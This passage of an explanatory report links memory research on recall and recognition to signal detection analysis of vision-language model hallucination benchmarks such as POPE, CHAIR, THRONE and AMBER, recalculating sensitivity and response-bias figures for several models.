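$$P(\text{Rn}\mid\text{Rc})\;\le\;\frac{P(\text{Rn})}{P(\text{Rc})}$$

If people recall 60 per cent of the targets and recognise 30 per cent, they can have recognised at most half of the words they recalled. If recall and recognition are not negatively related, people must have recognised at least 30 per cent of the words they recalled. The function predicts 40.5 per cent, near the middle of the possible range of 30 to 50 per cent.

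Differences between people can also push results towards the curve. Suppose one person recalls 80 per cent of the words and recognises 80 per cent, another scores 20 per cent on both tests, and for each of them recalling a word is unrelated to recognising it. In their combined results, recognition is 50 per cent overall but 68 per cent among recalled words. The combined results therefore show a relation that is absent from each person's own results, and the 68 per cent is not far from the predicted 62.5 per cent.

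A rejoinder, *Mathematical constraints and the Tulving-Wiseman law* (1993), answered Hintzman with experimental data. Riefer and Batchelder then tested the function in a way that takes the arithmetic into account. Of 253 sets of results that supporters of the law had classified as fitting it, 35 per cent differed significantly from its predictions. Riefer and Batchelder also rewrote the equation in an equivalent form and plotted the same kind of data again, and the variance explained fell from 91.6 per cent to 5.5 per cent. This casts doubt on the law but not on recognition failure, which is a direct count of words that people recalled but had not recognised.

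### Word frequency and the logic of dissociations

Common words are easier to recall than rare ones, but rare words are easier to recognise. Olson cites a 1954 study for the first result and studies from 1961 and 1967 for the second. According to generate-recognise theory, a common word such as "house" comes to mind easily, but people have come across it so often that they find it hard to tell whether it was on the list they studied.

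Psychologists call a variable's different effects on two tests a dissociation. In a single dissociation, a variable changes scores on one test but not the other, as associations between words did with recall and recognition. In a double dissociation, one variable changes scores only on the first test and another changes scores only on the second. Word frequency produces a stronger dissociation than either, because it moves scores on the two tests in opposite directions.

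Researchers have often taken dissociations, and double dissociations in particular, as proof of separate processes. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that this does not follow. Suppose that both tests depend only on the strength of a memory and that neither score ever falls as strength increases. Three invented conditions are enough to produce a double dissociation:

| Condition | Memory strength | Words recognised | Words recalled |
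|---|---|---|---|
| A | weak | 60% | 5% |
| B | medium | 95% | 5% |
| C | strong | 95% | 50% |

A variable can improve recall or recognition alone even when both depend on a single underlying quantity. Recall stays near its minimum while that quantity is low, and recognition soon reaches its maximum as the quantity rises. A variable that raises the quantity from low to moderate therefore improves only recognition, while one that raises it from moderate to high improves only recall.

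State-trace analysis avoids this mistake by plotting the score on one test against the score on the other, with one point for each condition. If the two scores depend on a single quantity *s*, then

$$\text{recall}=f(s),\qquad \text{recognition}=g(s)$$

The points must lie on a curve that never falls if *f* and *g* both rise with *s*, or one that never rises if *s* helps one test and harms the other. A curve that rises in one part and falls in another, which Dunn and Kirsner called a reversed association, requires at least two quantities. Word frequency moves recall and recognition in opposite directions, while longer study usually improves both, so these effects together are evidence against a single quantity.

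Even a reversed association doesn't prove that the mind has two separate memory systems. Generate-recognise theory, for example, has two quantities, the ease of finding a word and the ease of recognising it, but still treats recognition as part of recall. Hintzman (1990), in *Why are Formal Models Useful in Psychology?*, notes that models with one memory system can produce both dissociations and statistical independence between tests. In one of his examples, people who have learned to sort items into categories sometimes classify a category's most typical item, which they have never seen, better than the items they studied. Psychologists took this to mean that people store a separate summary of the category, until a simple model that stored only the studied items produced the same result.

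### One or two processes in recognition

Recognition may involve more than one process. Dual-process theories distinguish recollection, which brings back details of an earlier event, from familiarity, the sense of having met something before without knowing where. Gardiner (1988) used a method of Tulving's in which people write "R", for "remember", beside items they consciously remember. On a dual-process account, recall and recognition results partly agree because recollection helps with both tasks, but they can differ because people can recognise a word from familiarity alone. A common word may seem familiar even when it was not on the studied list, which would explain some recognition errors.

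Single-process theories use one scale of familiarity or strength for recognition. They can explain the advantage of rare words by assuming that people pay more attention to them during study or set different standards for common and rare words. Since both kinds of theory can explain the effect of word frequency on recognition, the effect is not evidence for one over the other. Wilson and Criss say that recent models of recognition have been very successful, but they object to separate explanations for separate tasks and suggest using cued recall to connect them.

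A model could also answer "yes" when asked about a computer mouse either because it detected one in the image or because it recognised a desk where one would be likely. The adversarial lures in POPE are hard for a model that relies on such context.

### How far the comparison with models holds

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. "What is the capital of France?" tests recall, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests recognition. The comparison works well for facts because a model has to retrieve them from what it learned in training. In the paper's experiments, models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it.

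Captioning an image differs from recalling a list. A person who leaves "chair" out of a recalled list may have forgotten it, but a vision-language model has the encoded image available at every step. Forgetting the picture therefore cannot explain why the model misses a clock or invents one, although Liu and colleagues found that the image has less influence later in a caption. A closer human comparison would be a person describing a photograph while holding it.

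Recall tests also mostly count omissions. The share of studied words that a person recalls corresponds to a caption's coverage, while CHAIR corresponds to the words people recall by mistake. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people study lists of 12 words that were all associated with a word missing from the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", and its missing word was "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40 per cent of the time and later recognised it too. This matches the shared-ability view, which expects models to confirm what they have invented.

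Generate-recognise theory would predict this, since any word a person writes down has already passed a check. A model that writes a caption directly has no separate check, so it could write "clock" and still answer "no" when asked whether there is one. False memories in people are therefore weak evidence about whether models confirm their own inventions.

The words already in a caption also act as cues. After "a kitchen with a stove and a", naming the next object is more like cued recall than free recall, whereas the question "Is there a sink?" gives the model the object's name without that context. If encoding specificity applied to models, they would sometimes describe an object correctly and then answer no when asked whether it was there. This can rarely have happened in the test by Li and colleagues, where InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answered yes for all or nearly all of the objects they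 had mentioned. Muter's students failed to recognise about 35 per cent of the common names they recalled, but they were choosing from a long list. A model's readiness to answer yes would also hide failures of this kind.

The difficulty of recognition depends on the lures, which the tester usually chooses. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Tulving and Thomson's participants had to pick the targets out of words they had thought of themselves, while Muter's false names came from the telephone directory. A higher score on yes/no questions than on captions therefore doesn't show that a model is better at checking than at describing, since harder lures could reverse the order. Comparing how the two scores change together across models, images or training methods is more useful.

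By this standard, Qian and colleagues found something close to a single dissociation when they blocked the direct route from image to answer. Captions became much less faithful, but accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions hardly changed. One underlying quantity could explain this if POPE is insensitive in that range. The results of the method that contrasts the image with a distorted copy are harder to explain this way. POPE accuracy with random lures and the share of real objects in captions are both higher in the unmodified model than in the blocked one. The contrast method raises accuracy further but lowers the share of real objects, which is a reversed association.

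The final gain of 1.2 points could be partly chance, though, because the standard error of an accuracy near 85 per cent is about 0.65 points on the 3,000 questions in one version of POPE. The second quantity could also be caption length or a readiness to say yes, neither of which has much to do with recognising objects. A convincing dissociation would need the same reversal in repeated runs, at equal coverage, and with a yes/no score that does not depend on how readily the model says yes.

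The equivalent of recognition failure in self-verification can be measured with a table for each model that counts how many of its true and false mentions it later confirms. Hintzman's warning about combined results also applies to these tables. If some images are clear and others are blurred, a model may describe the clear ones and answer questions about them correctly, but fail at both on the blurred ones. The combined table would then show a strong relation even if, within any one image, the model's answers did not help distinguish its true mentions from its false ones.

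## Separating the ability to tell from the readiness to say yes

A model can wrongly confirm an absent object because it cannot tell that the object is absent, or because it says yes on weak evidence. Accuracy and F1 mix these two causes. The distinction matters for captions because a model that recognises objects well but says yes too readily may still describe images faithfully when nobody asks it leading questions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates the two. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, draw a similar distinction for hallucination in general, between being unable to tell a reasonable continuation from a justified belief and having too low a threshold for asserting things.

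### Evidence and a threshold

Suppose a model has to say whether a photograph shows a clock. The theory reduces everything in the photograph that suggests a clock to one number, the evidence. A large clock on a white wall gives a high value, and an empty beach gives a low one. But a small clock in shadow may give a lower value than a round plate on a kitchen wall, so the values for photographs with and without a clock overlap. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

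A yes is a hit if the clock is in the photograph and a false alarm if it is not. The hit rate *H* is the share of present objects that the model confirms, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of absent objects (lures) that it confirms. Lowering the threshold for saying yes raises both rates. Raising *H* while lowering *F* requires evidence that better separates photographs with the clock from those without it.

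In the standard version of the theory, both sets of values follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread. Take one standard deviation as the unit, put the average for lures at 0 and call the average for present objects *d′*. This distance is the sensitivity, or how well the model can tell the two apart. If the threshold is at λ, then

$$F=\Phi(-\lambda),\qquad H=\Phi(d'-\lambda)$$

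where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The inverse function *z* turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(98%) is about 2. Applying it to both equations gives *z*(*F*) = −λ and *z*(*H*) = *d′* − λ. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The criterion *c* describes the readiness to say yes. It is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, λ − *d′*/2, which works out as

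$$c=-\tfrac12\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

A model with a negative *c* answers yes to some evidence that is more typical of absent objects than of present ones, while a model with a positive *c* answers no to some evidence that is more typical of present objects.

For example, a model that confirms 84 per cent of present objects and 16 per cent of lures has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. If its threshold drops by one standard deviation, it confirms 98 per cent of present objects and 50 per cent of lures. Its accuracy on a balanced test falls from 84 to 74 per cent and *c* falls to −1, but *d′* is still 2.

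A graph of *H* against *F* shows all the results that one level of sensitivity allows. Each threshold gives one point, and together the points form the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve:

$$H=\Phi\,[\,z(F)+d'\,]$$

Changing a model's threshold for saying yes moves it along its ROC curve, while changing its sensitivity moves it to a different curve. The area under the curve (AUC) therefore does not depend on the threshold. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

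The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because *z* is then infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a yes to the count and one question to the total:

$$H=\frac{\text{hits}+0.5}{\text{present objects}+1},\qquad F=\frac{\text{false alarms}+0.5}{\text{lures}+1}$$

MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the POPE study by Li and colleagues, needs the correction. With random lures, it said yes to all 1,500 questions about present objects and to 1,499 of the 1,500 about absent ones. Its corrected *d′* is 0.31, which is finite but nearly worthless because it depends on a single "no" in 3,000 answers.

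### POPE's scores recalculated

Li and colleagues published each model's accuracy and recall but not *d′* or *c*, which can be calculated from those figures. Recall is the hit rate, *H*, and because half of the questions are about lures, *F* equals 1 + *H* minus twice the accuracy. The last three columns below are new calculations from their percentages, without the log-linear correction.

| Model and lures | Accuracy | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
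|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, random | 54.4% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| mPLUG-Owl, random | 53.3% | 99.5% | 92.9% | 1.13 | −2.04 |
| MiniGPT-4, random | 77.8% | 82.7% | 27.0% | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 88.7% | 93.9% | 16.5% | 2.52 | −0.29 |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 81.4% | 93.9% | 31.2% | 2.04 | −0.53 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 74.4% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 1.64 | −0.68 |

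MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA have almost the same sensitivity, although MiniGPT-4 is far more accurate and LLaVA is close to chance. They differ in their readiness to say yes. LLaVA's threshold is about two standard deviations below the midpoint, while MiniGPT-4's is close to it. If LLaVA's threshold had been at the midpoint, it would have answered Φ(1.54/2), or about 78 per cent, of the questions correctly, which is MiniGPT-4's score.

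LLaVA's value is much less certain than MiniGPT-4's, though. LLaVA missed only three of the 1,500 present objects, and *z* changes quickly near 100 per cent, so one miss instead of three would have raised its *d′* to 1.87, and six would have lowered it to 1.32. The standard error is about 0.19 for LLaVA and 0.05 for MiniGPT-4, so a 95 per cent interval for LLaVA runs from roughly 1.2 to 1.9. The interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the questions as independent, although each image has six. LLaVA could therefore be noticeably better or worse than MiniGPT-4 at telling present objects from absent ones, but there is no evidence here that it is worse. Their *d′* values are also fairly close with popular lures (1.24 for LLaVA and 1.04 for MiniGPT-4) and adversarial ones (0.88 and 0.96).

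A developer would treat the two weaknesses differently. LLaVA's accuracy could rise by more than 20 points if it required stronger evidence before answering yes. MiniGPT-4's threshold is already nearly optimal for a balanced test, so it can only improve by recognising objects better.

### Why harder lures change the criterion

InstructBLIP's hit rate was almost the same with all three kinds of lure because all three versions ask the same questions about present objects, as Neuhaus and Hein point out in *RePOPE* (2025). False alarms rose from 16 per cent with random lures to 45 per cent with adversarial ones, and *d′* fell from 2.5 to 1.6. This would be expected if a picture of a keyboard gives stronger false evidence for an absent computer mouse than for an absent giraffe.

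But *c* also fell, from −0.29 to −0.68, which could have happened without InstructBLIP becoming readier to say yes when the lures became harder. The threshold lies *z*(*H*) standard deviations below the average for present objects. That distance was 1.55 with random lures and 1.50 with adversarial ones, so the threshold hardly moved relative to present objects. The average for lures rose by about 0.9, which raised the midpoint between the two averages by half as much. Since *c* is the distance from the midpoint to the threshold, it fell by about 0.4.

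A value of *c* therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions. Two models can be compared on *c* if they answered the same questions, but a value from POPE cannot be compared with one from a test with different lures. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, make the same objection to tests of whether an AI agent should act. To fix this, they use questions with a computed score for the evidence. A typical question is whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and the score measures how much closer the action brings the room to its normal state. The correct answer is yes whenever the score is above zero, so all models have the same reference point. To do this for images, researchers would need a score for how strongly each picture indicates that each object is present.

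### Newer models and wrong labels

POPE's main measure, F1, also depends on the readiness to say yes. Neuhaus and Hein published the counts for 17 newer models, including several from the InternVL2.5, Ovis2 and PaliGemma families. With random lures, these counts give *d′* values between 2.9 and 3.4, well above those of the 2023 models, and *c* values between −0.14 and 0.85. The F1 ranking largely follows *c*. InternVL2.5-78B has the highest *d′*, 3.37, but ranks twelfth by F1, while LLaVA-NeXT-Llama ranks fifth with a *d′* of 2.92, among the lowest. False alarms are so rare with random lures that a model that says yes more readily gains more F1 from the extra hits than it loses from the extra false alarms.

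Some of the labels are also wrong. Two people rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3 per cent of the questions labelled "yes" should have been labelled "no", and that another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Only 1.7 per cent of the "no" labels were wrong. In one case, the annotators had labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. A model that correctly says there is no laptop is marked as having missed one, which makes it look overcautious.

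Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous questions lowers the *c* of InternVL2.5-78B from 0.73 to 0.24, so much of its apparent caution was due to the labels. The ranking by *d′* also changes. InternVL2.5-78B rises to 3.60, but the smaller InternVL2.5-26B overtakes it, rising from 3.26 to 3.91. A variant of the 26B model reaches about 4.15, but that value depends on just two misses. Differences of this size between good models are weak evidence of which one recognises objects better.

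According to *DASH* (2025), current vision-language models produce so few false alarms on POPE, and so many of those are labelling errors, that the benchmark is saturated. Neuhaus and Hein found that correcting the labels on the random version almost doubled the number of false alarms for most models. A caption researcher using the original labels can therefore miss about half of the errors they would most want to count.

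### A mention as an unprompted yes

The theory can also describe captions. Writing "a clock on the wall" is much like answering yes to "Is there a clock?", and not mentioning a clock is much like answering no. A caption is then a set of 80 decisions, one for each kind of object in COCO. The hit rate is the share of present objects that the caption names, which is its coverage. The false-alarm rate is the share of absent objects that it names.

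POPE asks about as many present objects as absent ones, but if an image contains three of the 80 kinds, its caption has 77 chances to go wrong and three to go right. With *P* kinds present and *A* absent, the expected share of false mentions is

$$\text{CHAIR}_I\approx\frac{A\,F}{P\,H+A\,F}$$

Suppose the model names 60 per cent of the present objects and 1 per cent of the absent ones. On average it names 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 real objects and 77 × 0.01 = 0.77 invented ones, so CHAIR_I is about 30 per cent. If *F*, the share of absent objects it names, falls to 0.3 per cent, it names only 0.23 invented objects and CHAIR_I falls to about 11 per cent.

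With the same rates, the model's accuracy on POPE would be 79.5 per cent before the change and 79.9 per cent after it, a difference smaller than the score's standard error of about 0.7 points. Among 1,500 lures, the model would make about 15 false alarms before the change and four or five after it. POPE could therefore fail to distinguish two models even when the share of invented objects in one model's captions is nearly three times that in the other's. This could weaken the relation between POPE and CHAIR rankings even if checking and describing depended on the same ability.

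A longer caption acts like a lower threshold, because the model has to name objects for which it has less evidence. In the table, the threshold drops while sensitivity stays at 2.58, the value for *H* = 60 per cent and *F* = 1 per cent. The last column gives the share of false mentions among those added since the row above.

| *F* | Coverage (*H*) | Objects named | CHAIR_I | False among added mentions |
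|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 1.0 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 43% | 1.5 | 15% | 29% |
| 1% | 60% | 2.6 | 30% | 52% |
| 3% | 76% | 4.6 | 50% | 76% |

The model in the table has the same sensitivity in every row, yet most of the objects it adds in the last two steps are false. The rise in invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's later sentences could therefore happen without any loss of sensitivity, although Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the image does lose influence.

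Caption lengths in Li and colleagues' study fit the idea of a lower threshold. Four of their five models wrote longer captions when asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", and all four had a higher CHAIR_I. mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from 36 to 99 words and its CHAIR_I rose from 14.8 to 30.2 per cent, while MultiModal-GPT's grew from 12 to 46 words and its score rose from 11.1 to 18.2 per cent. InstructBLIP's captions became one word shorter and its score barely changed. But length is only a rough guide to the threshold. MiniGPT-4's captions grew from 25 to 116 words, yet its CHAIR_I rose only from 6.7 to 9.2 per cent. A model can also lengthen a caption with remarks about the mood or the light, which name no objects.

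### Whether captions and answers share one threshold

MiniGPT-4 must also require much stronger evidence to name an object in a caption than to confirm one when asked. With random lures, it said yes to 27 per cent of the absent objects. If it named absent objects as readily in its captions, it would invent about 21 objects per image and name two or three real ones, giving a CHAIR_I of about 89 per cent. Its measured score was at most 9.2 per cent.

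A higher threshold alone does not explain the result. At a *d′* of 1.55, a model can bring CHAIR_I down to 9 per cent only by naming fewer than one in a hundred of the objects present, and MiniGPT-4's captions clearly name more than that. To name half of the objects present at the same CHAIR_I, a model would need a *d′* of about 2.9. Taken literally, this means that MiniGPT-4 was better at telling present objects from absent ones when describing an image than when answering questions, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues argue for LLaVA-1.5.

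The result has other explanations. MiniGPT-4 may have answered some questions without using the image much, which would lower its *d′* on POPE without affecting its captions. The calculation also relies on the far tail of the normal distribution, where small departures from the assumed shape have large effects. And in a caption, the decision about one object depends on the others, because the word "keyboard" makes "mouse" more likely. The result is too uncertain to show which ability is stronger, but it casts doubt on applying *d′* from POPE directly to captions.

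*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) shows that treating every mention as a yes also goes too far. "A bench for people to sit on" mentions people without asserting that there are any in the picture. The same is true of "a painting of a ship", "no cars are visible" and, to some extent, "possibly a remote control". In captions from five models, Hsu and colleagues found that such non-assertive mentions made up 1.3 per cent of all mentions for LLaVA-1.5 and between 4.2 and 5.0 per cent for the four newer models.

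Even a small proportion matters for the newer models, because they invent far fewer objects. Among mentions that did assert an object, 28.2 per cent were false for LLaVA-1.5 and between 5.7 and 8.9 per cent for the others. CHAIR counted about half of the non-assertive mentions in the researchers' test set as hallucinations. If it does the same in ordinary captions, this adds about 2.5 percentage points to the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose true rate is 6.6 per cent, but only about 0.6 points to LLaVA-1.5's. "Possibly a remote control" is closer to "maybe" than to "yes", and the simple one-threshold theory does not account for such answers.

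### Tests of the theory on language models

The formulas for *d′* and *c* give a number for any pair of rates, even if the theory doesn't describe the model that produced those rates. One way to test whether the theory fits is to change something that should affect only the readiness to say yes and see whether sensitivity (*d′*) stays the same.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this separation in six open-weight language models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Some prompts stated that 20 per cent of the texts in the study came from an AI, and others that 80 per cent did. The higher figure should make a model readier to answer "AI" (a shift in the criterion) but no better at recognising AI texts (*d′*). The 72 comparisons covered each model, stage of training, set of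 texts and order of the answer options. In 58 of them, the model gave nearly every text the same answer in at least one condition, so the criterion could hardly be measured. In the other 14, the criterion moved reliably every time and *d′* moved reliably in three.

The separation was good but not perfect. Across all 72 comparisons, *c* changed by 1.19 on average and *d′* by 0.14, and the change in *d′* was statistically reliable in 28. These changes had no consistent direction. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed *c* by 0.78 on average. In an extreme case, OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89 per cent of the short chat messages with one order and for none with the other. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt in combination. This is presumably also true of POPE, where rewording the question could change *c* considerably.

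Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar separation in how models refuse requests. They counted a refusal as a yes, so refusing a dangerous request was a hit and refusing a harmless one was a false alarm. They varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. Across 13 models, the type of prompt accounted for 28.6 per cent of the variation in *c* that other factors did not explain, but only 8.0 per cent of the corresponding variation in *d′*. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. However, the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only about 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten models.

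Dong and colleagues changed the criterion by altering the model's internal activations. They found a direction that separated its yes answers from its no answers, and added it while the model was deciding whether to call a software tool. One version of Mistral-Small-24B then called the tool in 55 per cent of cases instead of 37, and *c* fell from 0.39 to −0.13. This experiment could not have shown a large loss of sensitivity, because they used only settings that kept *d′* within 25 per cent of its original value. A stronger result comes from models they trained to imitate altered copies of themselves. The criterion moved on six other benchmarks, while AUC, measured on five of them, stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value.

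### Where the theory fits less well

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature works like the rewards and penalties that experimenters use to make people more or less willing to say yes. Three language models each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its answer as the evidence for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

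Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest moved the criterion, but it also raised AUC by between 0.07 and 0.15. AUC would have stayed the same if temperature affected only the criterion. The models had not become more knowledgeable; the accuracy of Llama-3-Base on one set of questions fell from 59.2 to 33.6 per cent over the same range. Cacioli's explanation is that changing the temperature changes the answer that the model writes and is then scored on, whereas a person in a perception experiment sees the same picture whatever their threshold.

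Captions have the same problem, because a change that makes a model readier to name objects also changes the text it continues from, and therefore the evidence for its later decisions. On POPE, the image and the question stay the same however ready the model is to say yes, so separating *d′* from *c* is more trustworthy for POPE answers than for captions.

Cacioli also checked the assumption of equal spread. If the two distributions have the same spread, a plot of *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) at several thresholds is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope is lower if the evidence varies more for true items than for false ones. The slope is typically about 0.8 in human recognition memory. In Cacioli's experiment, it was below 1 in all 42 conditions and mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. A likely reason is that a model knows some correct answers very well and others only barely.

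The comparison of LLaVA with MiniGPT-4 depends on this assumption. Their thresholds are so far apart that the slope of the line between them matters. For unequal spread, the usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[\,z(H)-s\,z(F)\,]$$

where *s* is the slope. It equals *d′* when *s* is 1. With the human value of 0.8, it comes to 2.0 for LLaVA and 1.6 for MiniGPT-4, so LLaVA would appear to be the better judge. POPE's published scores give only one point per model, which is not enough to estimate the slope. What can safely be concluded is that LLaVA's low accuracy does not show low sensitivity. Whether the two models are equally sensitive remains open. Researchers could settle it by recording the probability of "yes" for each question and calculating AUC, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

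Some errors come from misleading evidence. A bias towards yes or no shifts all answers alike, as Laubrock notes, so it cannot push sensitivity (*d′*) below zero. A negative *d′* means that the model says yes to false claims more often than to true ones. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 vision-language models whether two photographs showed the same animal. In the hardest pairs, different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different. Seventeen of the models did worse than chance on these pairs, and a stricter threshold for saying yes would not have helped them. They presumably judged by general appearance instead of the markings that identify an individual.

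Both kinds of error can occur in one model. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examines yes/no questions about object properties. For colours, the image pushed the models' answers in the right direction on average, but not far enough. Recalibrating the answers reduced false alarms by 11 to 17 percentage points in three models. For materials, such as wood or metal, the visual evidence was often misleading. A better threshold might therefore correct only some of the errors behind a low benchmark score.

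The criterion can also reflect a bias toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model should act. Four of the models had little reluctance to act but a strong bias toward answering "No". The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers accounted for this kind of bias. POPE has no reversed questions, so LLaVA's *c* of −2.1 could mean that the model accepts weak evidence for objects or only that it tends to answer "Yes". Of these, only accepting weak evidence would be likely to produce invented objects in a caption, because writing a caption doesn't involve answering "Yes" or "No".

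## Do models that score well on yes/no tests invent fewer objects?

Two comparisons of models from 2023 and early 2024 gave conflicting results on whether models with higher yes/no scores write more faithful descriptions. Kaul and colleagues found almost no relation across 11 models, but Wang and colleagues' results for nine models show a strong one.

A rank correlation puts both answers on one scale. If *n* models have a rank on each test, and *D* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

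$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. If the scores roughly follow normal distributions, then at a correlation of 0.2 the model with the higher yes/no score is the more faithful of two models about 56 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance. At 0.83, this rises to about 81 per cent.

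### Eleven models on THRONE

Kaul and colleagues built THRONE to score free descriptions one kind of object at a time, as POPE scores yes/no answers. They gave each model 5,000 COCO images and the prompt "Describe this image in detail." Three sizes of the language model FLAN-T5, which never saw the images, then read each description and judged whether it implied that a person was present, then a bicycle, and so on through all 80 categories. Each size answered three wordings of every question, and the researchers discarded any verdict on which the nine answers disagreed, usually about 3 per cent of the total.

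They then compared the verdicts with COCO's labels. Precision (*P*) is the share of mentioned objects that are really in the image, and recall (*R*) is the description's coverage. Kaul and colleagues calculated both for each category and averaged over the categories, so that common objects such as people would not dominate. Their main score combines the two averages and gives precision more weight:

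$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}$$

LLaVA-v1.3, for example, had a precision of 79.9 per cent and a recall of 65.3 per cent, which gives a score of 76.5.

The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was 0.2. It rose to 0.4 when the researchers replaced POPE with POPE-C, their version that asks about all 80 categories in all 5,000 images.

POPE's choice of questions explains part of the low figure. Kaul and colleagues also scored the models' descriptions on a POPE-style sample of images and categories instead of the full set. The scores rose by more than 10 points on average, and the order of the models changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of description scores, calculated from their table, is about 0.80. So even if every model's answers had matched its descriptions exactly, sampling alone would have kept the correlation with POPE below 1.

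They also had people examine 71 false mentions from the descriptions. Only two were confusions between similar objects, such as calling a squash racket a tennis racket, and the other 69 were inventions. This fits the view that many errors in descriptions come from the model's expectations about the scene, which a yes/no test may not measure well.

The two kinds of hallucination have a weak positive correlation across the 11 models. Kaul and colleagues write that they are "often anti-correlated", but that claim depends on a few pairs of successive models.

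### Nine models on AMBER

Wang and colleagues had each model describe 1,004 images and answer 14,216 yes/no questions about them. They chose the images from sources that developers were unlikely to have used for training. About a third of the questions asked whether an object was present, and more than half asked about an attribute such as colour, number or action. The rest asked whether two objects were touching.

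Their F1 score for the yes/no questions treats "no" as the positive class, so a model scores well if it rejects most false claims and few true ones. The *d′* in the table was calculated for this report from the published results for attribute questions, which are evenly split between yes and no.

| Model | Yes/no F1 | *d′*, attributes | CHAIR | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 18.9 | 0.96 | 21.6% | 50.1% |
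| LLaVA | 32.7 | 0.93 | 11.5% | 51.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7 | 1.00 | 13.6% | 63.0% |
| CogVLM | 72.3 | 1.08 | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.7 | 1.50 | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 78.5 | 1.68 | 10.6% | 52.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 81.7 | 1.42 | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 84.9 | 1.83 | 5.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4V | 87.4 | 1.84 | 4.6% | 67.1% |

The squared differences between the models' F1 ranks and their ranks for low CHAIR add up to 20, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 20)/(9 × 80), or about 0.83. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs, the model with the higher yes/no score also invented a smaller share of the objects it mentioned.

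A readiness to say yes could have produced some of this. mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA, the two lowest scorers, said yes to more than 90 per cent of the questions about absent objects. The correct answer to every question about an object's presence was "no", so a model that always said no would have got them all right. Sensitivity therefore can't be separated from the criterion on these questions, but it can on the attribute questions. MiniGPT-4's F1 is more than three times mPLUG-Owl's, but their *d′* values are nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from the criterion. Across all nine models, though, *d′* has a rank correlation of 0.80 with low CHAIR, almost as high as F1's, so the relation does not depend on the criterion alone.

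The correlation may still not reflect a specific link between checking and describing. The attribute questions are about details such as a dog's colour, while CHAIR counts whole objects. A correlation between such different measures could just mean that models with better training and larger components are better at most things. GPT-4V, for example, had the highest yes/no score, the lowest CHAIR score and the highest coverage.

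The relation also disappears among models of similar ability. CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP have F1 scores between 72 and 82, and within this group the correlation is −0.8. CogVLM has the lowest F1 of the four but invented the fewest objects. This is weak evidence of a negative relation, because four models in random order would give −0.8 or lower one time in six, and nobody chose this group in advance. But it suggests that a difference of a few points on a yes/no test is a poor reason to prefer one model over another.

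In two model families, the version with the better yes/no F1 had the worse CHAIR score. Wang and colleagues found that going from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 to the 13-billion one improved CHAIR from 7.8 to 7.0 per cent but lowered F1 by about a point. The larger version of MiniGPT-4 had a better F1 than the smaller one (66.7 against 64.7) but a worse CHAIR (14.3 per cent against 13.6). All of these differences are small.

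### Why the two comparisons disagree

The nine AMBER models differ far more in ability than the 11 THRONE models. The AMBER models' F1 scores range from 19 to 87, and almost any test would detect differences that large. Removing the two weakest models lowers the correlation from 0.83 to 0.68, and also removing GPT-4V lowers it to 0.49. For THRONE, Kaul and colleagues chose models whose language component had about 7 billion parameters. Ten of the 11 scored between 66.7 and 77.5 on THRONE, so small measurement errors could easily change their order.

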